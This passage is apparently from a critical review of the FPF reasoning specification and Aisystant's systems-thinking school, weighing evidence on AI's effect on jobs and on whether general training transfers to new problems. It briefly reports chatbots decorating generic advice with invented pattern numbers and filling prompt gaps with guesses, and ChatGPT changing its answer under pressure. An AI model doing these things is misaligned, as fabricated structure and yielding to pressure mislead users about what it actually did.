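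A user who leaves FPF to the model without knowing the patterns can't easily tell whether the model applied them. Forgeplan warns that chatbots often decorate generic advice with pattern numbers, and suggests ways to detect this. One is to ask for the heading in the file and look it up, which is a good check because it compares the answer with something outside the chat. Another is to repeat the question a few messages later and see whether the answer keeps the same structure. This proves little, since the model can copy its first answer, and a fresh chat would be a fairer test. Even if the model passed every check, the user would know only that it had followed the pattern, not whether the pattern had improved the answer.

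Forgeplan's warning is also hard to reconcile with its account of how agents treat missing information. FPF distinguishes a closed world, where anything absent from the record counts as false, from an open one, where absence proves nothing. For example, a passenger missing from the flight manifest is not on the plane, but a host may have forgotten to put a guest on the party list. Forgeplan claims that an AI agent works in a strictly closed world, where whatever the prompt omits doesn't exist, but a chatbot that invents patterns is filling gaps with guesses. The practical advice still holds, because marking where the instructions are complete and where they are not makes both mistakes less likely.

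### Use by others and the missing comparison

Several outside projects now build on FPF. agentskill.sh, a catalogue of add-ons for AI agents, lists a plugin from the developer NeoLab in which the AI generates options and people decide, with a record of every step from hypothesis to decision. The plugin's reliability scores are estimates if their computation starts from someone's judgment of the evidence, although the listing advertises "Computed reliability scores, not estimates".

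*FPF for Analysts*, a talk at the Analyst Days conference, covers how to spell out an underspecified task, record a decision and check a text for inaccurate meaning. It applies the same techniques to work with non-human assistants. This makes it the closest thing to a documented lesson in working with AI, though it is a single talk and not a course.

Forgeplan also lists 25 situations in which it thinks FPF would help. In one, a radiologist writes "lesion, most likely benign", and the clinician takes this as a diagnosis and puts off further imaging. A year later, it turns out that the radiologist had considered three hypotheses and that this was not the strongest. Forgeplan proposes a pattern that requires the radiologist to report all three, with the criteria for telling them apart. The mistake is plausible and the remedy sensible, but Forgeplan offers the case as an illustration and names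 no hospital that has tried the remedy.

No one appears to have published a measured comparison of work done with and without FPF. Levenchuk contrasts the two in his agent-stack example but doesn't measure the difference. He also says that working projects already use FPF, but he names no project and reports no result. His pattern C.28 requires people who make causal claims to distinguish an association from the effect of an intervention, but there is not yet evidence of even an association between using FPF and better work.

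A first test would need few resources. Researchers could give one AI model the same set of project questions with no extra instructions, with a one-page checklist, and with the full specification, then have experts grade the answers without knowing which was which. The comparison with the checklist matters most, because one page of instructions to define terms, list the alternatives and name the missing evidence might provide most of the benefit. If it did, a seven-megabyte specification would be hard to justify for everyday questions. The specification might still be worth its length in projects where many people and agents hand decisions to one another for months, but testing that would take about as long as the projects themselves.

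## Does training in general thinking keep people useful beside AI?

The school's courses promise that general thinking pays off at work, but they don't present this as a career plan for people whose colleagues include AI agents. Such a plan can be pieced together in four steps:

1. AI takes over tasks with known methods, so applied skills lose value.
2. Unfamiliar problems remain for people to solve.
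3. Training in the intellect stack makes people better at solving them.
4. People should therefore train the stack first and pick up applied skills as needed.

The first step of the argument is a reconstruction. Aisystant argues that applied skills lose value because they become outdated. If a method takes a year to learn professionally, a person can learn thirty in thirty years, and by then the first is "hopelessly outdated". This calculation doesn't involve AI, and it assumes that people stop updating a method once they have learned it.

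The school, Aisystant, states most of the other steps more directly. It holds that there is no project in which everything is known, so new problems will keep coming, but it doesn't argue that they will come to people rather than to AI. It also claims that a strong intellect learns new theories much faster, and it teaches systems thinking and methodology before the applied courses.

### The advice on careers

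These texts don't rank professions or forecast who will lose work. Their closest advice on choosing a profession is a procedure for staffing a project. It starts with dividing the world into systems and picking the ones that matter. The next step is choosing a method for working on them, and only then looking for a human or AI agent who has mastered it. This helps an employer more than a job seeker, who wants to know which methods employers will still hire people to use.

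The school says more about changing roles. It expects everyone to play many roles in life, and Aisystant's English sales page, *Agency By Design*, offers a course to help people "navigate life's evolving roles". Aisystant's *What Is Systems Thinking?*, part of the beginners' course, says that someone who has mastered systems thinking can get up to speed in a new field in two weeks, while someone without it might need several years. The course also recommends systems thinking to anyone who hopes to become "Chief Transformation Officer of a large business".

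Aisystant gives no data for the two-week figure, and it is probably comparing two different achievements. A newcomer may well learn in two weeks who does what in a hospital and which documents pass between departments, but the person who takes several years is learning to treat patients. Aisystant concedes on the same page that systems thinking "does not replace applied mastery", which makes the promise more believable but much less useful to anyone who needs a job in the new field.

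### Who has lost work so far

Newport, in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly suggested that AI will automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, though Newport adds that some AI leaders have begun to retreat from such predictions. In *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России* ("Risks of AI Adoption for Employment in Russia"), the economist Kapeliushnikov (2026) scores occupations by their risk from AI in Russia, where most of Levenchuk's readers work. These scores measure potential impact, so a high score isn't evidence that anyone has lost a job.

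Payroll records are better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Oninvest's *AI will destroy 34 million U.S. jobs by 2030* cites similar findings from Anthropic. Since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, job seekers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations have become about 14% less likely to find work within a month.

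Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found much less in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of them. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do long tasks, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. Skilled work in general hasn't collapsed either, but the writer Scott Young argues that a career skill has to stay useful for decades, so the state of today's labor market isn't enough to decide whether to learn it.

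The evidence supports the first step for beginners but hardly at all for experienced people, which is a problem for a plan that puts applied skills second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from books more easily than what they learn on the job. If so, a 22-year-old who puts off learning a trade to study sixteen general disciplines is also putting off the kind of knowledge that seems to protect people. The risk is much smaller for Levenchuk's usual student, who already has a degree and a profession.

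### Does general training carry over to new problems?

Psychologists have looked for far transfer for decades, and the results for brain training are poor. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli, Tatlidil and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments) of training that included memory drills, video games, music and chess. Memory drills improved performance on similar memory tasks. On distant tasks such as reasoning, the average benefit across all the programs was zero once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

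Levenchuk could fairly reply that his school's stack teaches concepts and methods people can use deliberately, whereas a memory drill exercises a raw capacity. Chess is unlikely to help an analyst with loan memos, but an analyst who has learned to separate a document from the thing it describes can apply that distinction in any office.

Research on teaching critical thinking gives this reply some support. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard, Borokhovski and colleagues, 2015) pooled 341 effects from experiments and quasi-experiments that used standardized tests. The average gain was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all helped, and the school uses some version of each. But the gains were on tests of critical thinking, which resemble the lessons far more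 than a new job does.

Fong and Nisbett (1991) came closer to the school's claim in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*. They taught students one general principle, that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples either from sport or from ability testing. Students tested immediately did about equally well on both subjects. Two weeks later, they did worse on the subject they hadn't practised, though still better than untrained students. So a concept can carry over to a new subject, but it seems to stay partly tied to the examples people learned it from. This is encouraging for a school that wants people to learn thinking once and use it everywhere, but the decline within two weeks makes it less encouraging about benefits over decades.

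Aisystant claims that systems thinking would take decades to emerge from practice alone. A 2008 review by Abrami and colleagues partly supports this. The average gain was only 0.09 standard deviations when teachers taught a subject and left the principles of critical thinking implicit. The largest gain, 0.94, came from teaching the principles separately and also applying them within a subject. The 2015 review found much smaller differences between the approaches, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, both reviews support learning a general discipline alongside an applied one, and neither gives a reason to finish the general part first.

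### When AI also handles the unfamiliar

If the training works, people still compete with AI systems that are also improving at general thinking. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks their progress by their *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR has found that it doubles within months.

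METR mostly uses software tasks with checkable answers, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs supervision. A reasonable reply from Levenchuk's course is that in life "you first need to pose a problem, and only then solve it", and that posing it is harder. METR's staff posed the problems in these tests. But it would be rash to plan a thirty-year career assuming that models will stay bad at deciding what to work on.

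Selitskiy and Inoue (2025), in *Education Paradigm Shift To Maintain Human Competitive Advantage Over AI*, base their plan for education on AI's limits. They list what language models can't do well, including forming a coherent model of the world, pursuing knowledge actively and holding a position of their own, and they want schools to develop those abilities in people. They call the underlying causes unfixable with current technology. Part of their evidence is a set of long conversations about Japanese grammar in which ChatGPT kept changing its answer under pressure. That was a real fault in the model they used, but a list of AI's weaknesses is a poor foundation for a curriculum, because a curriculum takes years to work and models change within months.

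Levenchuk avoids that mistake because he assumes that models will get stronger, but stronger models may also learn what he teaches people. His school describes its conceptual minimum as one for a "civilized person and civilized AI", and remarks that AI agents may read its course texts too. FPF goes further by putting much of the same discipline in a file for agents. A student needs months to learn to ask what a word refers to, while an agent can load that instruction in seconds. If knowing the disciplines no longer sets people apart, their advantage has to lie in choosing aims, judging results or taking responsibility for them.

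Levenchuk gives roughly this answer in the April 2026 readme to FPF. The user remains "the principal", the party the agent acts for, and the agent follows the user's framing of the problem. As models improve, he expects the bottleneck to move from reasoning to coordination, selection, safe delegation and checking work across roles. He also warns that FPF users without good questions and "minimal rational literacy" will just get better-structured, confident nonsense.

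He is defending a specification there, and the answer is weaker as a defense of anyone's career. People become principals because they own something or hold a position, whether or not they have studied ontology. One credit officer might be responsible for memos that ten analysts used to write. The need for a principal would then keep the officer employed, but not the analysts. The school also doesn't reserve positions for people. In Aisystant's *Intelligent agents in systems*, AI agents occupy positions just as people and organizations do, although the course mentions only people and organizations as owners of assets.

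Training could more plausibly improve how well people judge results. General concepts help a reviewer notice when a report has one hypothesis but should have three. But deciding which of three hypotheses about a lesion is right takes a radiologist, or an AI system that reads scans better than a radiologist does. So the need to check AI's work is a reason to keep some applied mastery, at least as long as experts can still catch the errors. It also suggests that, instead of following the reconstructed plan, people could learn one field deeply and use the stack to work with everyone outside it.

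### Graduates and critics

No one appears to have published figures on what the school's graduates earn, how often they change fields or how long they then take to become useful. The student remarks and the single rescued project described earlier are testimonials, with no comparison group.

*Что дало обучение на MBA* ("What an MBA Gave Its Graduates"), from mba.su, reports on a survey of 1,948 people who finished MBA programs at 34 Russian schools in 2023 and 2024. At Skolkovo, the leader on this measure, 54% of MBA graduates reported higher income, with a median rise of 100%. This is more evidence than Levenchuk's school offers, but it lacks a comparison group, and the ambitious managers who enroll in MBA programs might have earned more anyway. A useful study of Levenchuk's school would follow applicants who got a place and applicants who narrowly missed one. It would ask their employers,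 without telling them who had attended, how well each person coped after changing fields.

The employers would need to report something specific. In Forgeplan's example, a manager can't justify a promotion with a performance review that reads "Anna does good work". Its remedy, based on FPF, is to record which capabilities Anna acquired, which work she completed alone and how her role expanded. The school could ask the same of its graduates with little effort.

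Levenchuk might object to this demand for evidence. He calls it unreasonable to decide on FPF only by other organizations' benchmark results, since firms often bet on ways of working that logically fit their problems. That is fair for a team that can try FPF for a month and drop it. But a person who spends several years on general disciplines can't get that time back, so a longer commitment should require more evidence. A two-month introductory course seems a reasonable gamble for a manager who often changes industries.

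Independent criticism of the career argument is hard to find, but some people doubt the general approach. Maxim Tsepkov, a software architect who favors systems thinking, opened a 2024 talk with an objection from an earlier conference, "Why so complicated?" The objection was that specialized models, the standard ways of drawing a business process or a software system, already exist and should be enough. Tsepkov answers that people make mistakes when they apply these models mechanically. His talk explains how to use systems thinking together with the models, which an analyst still has to know. *Review of the system theory as a field of knowledge* is more sardonic about the market for systems thinking courses, noting that advertisements call systems thinking essential for leaders and that some children's toys carry labels promising to develop it.
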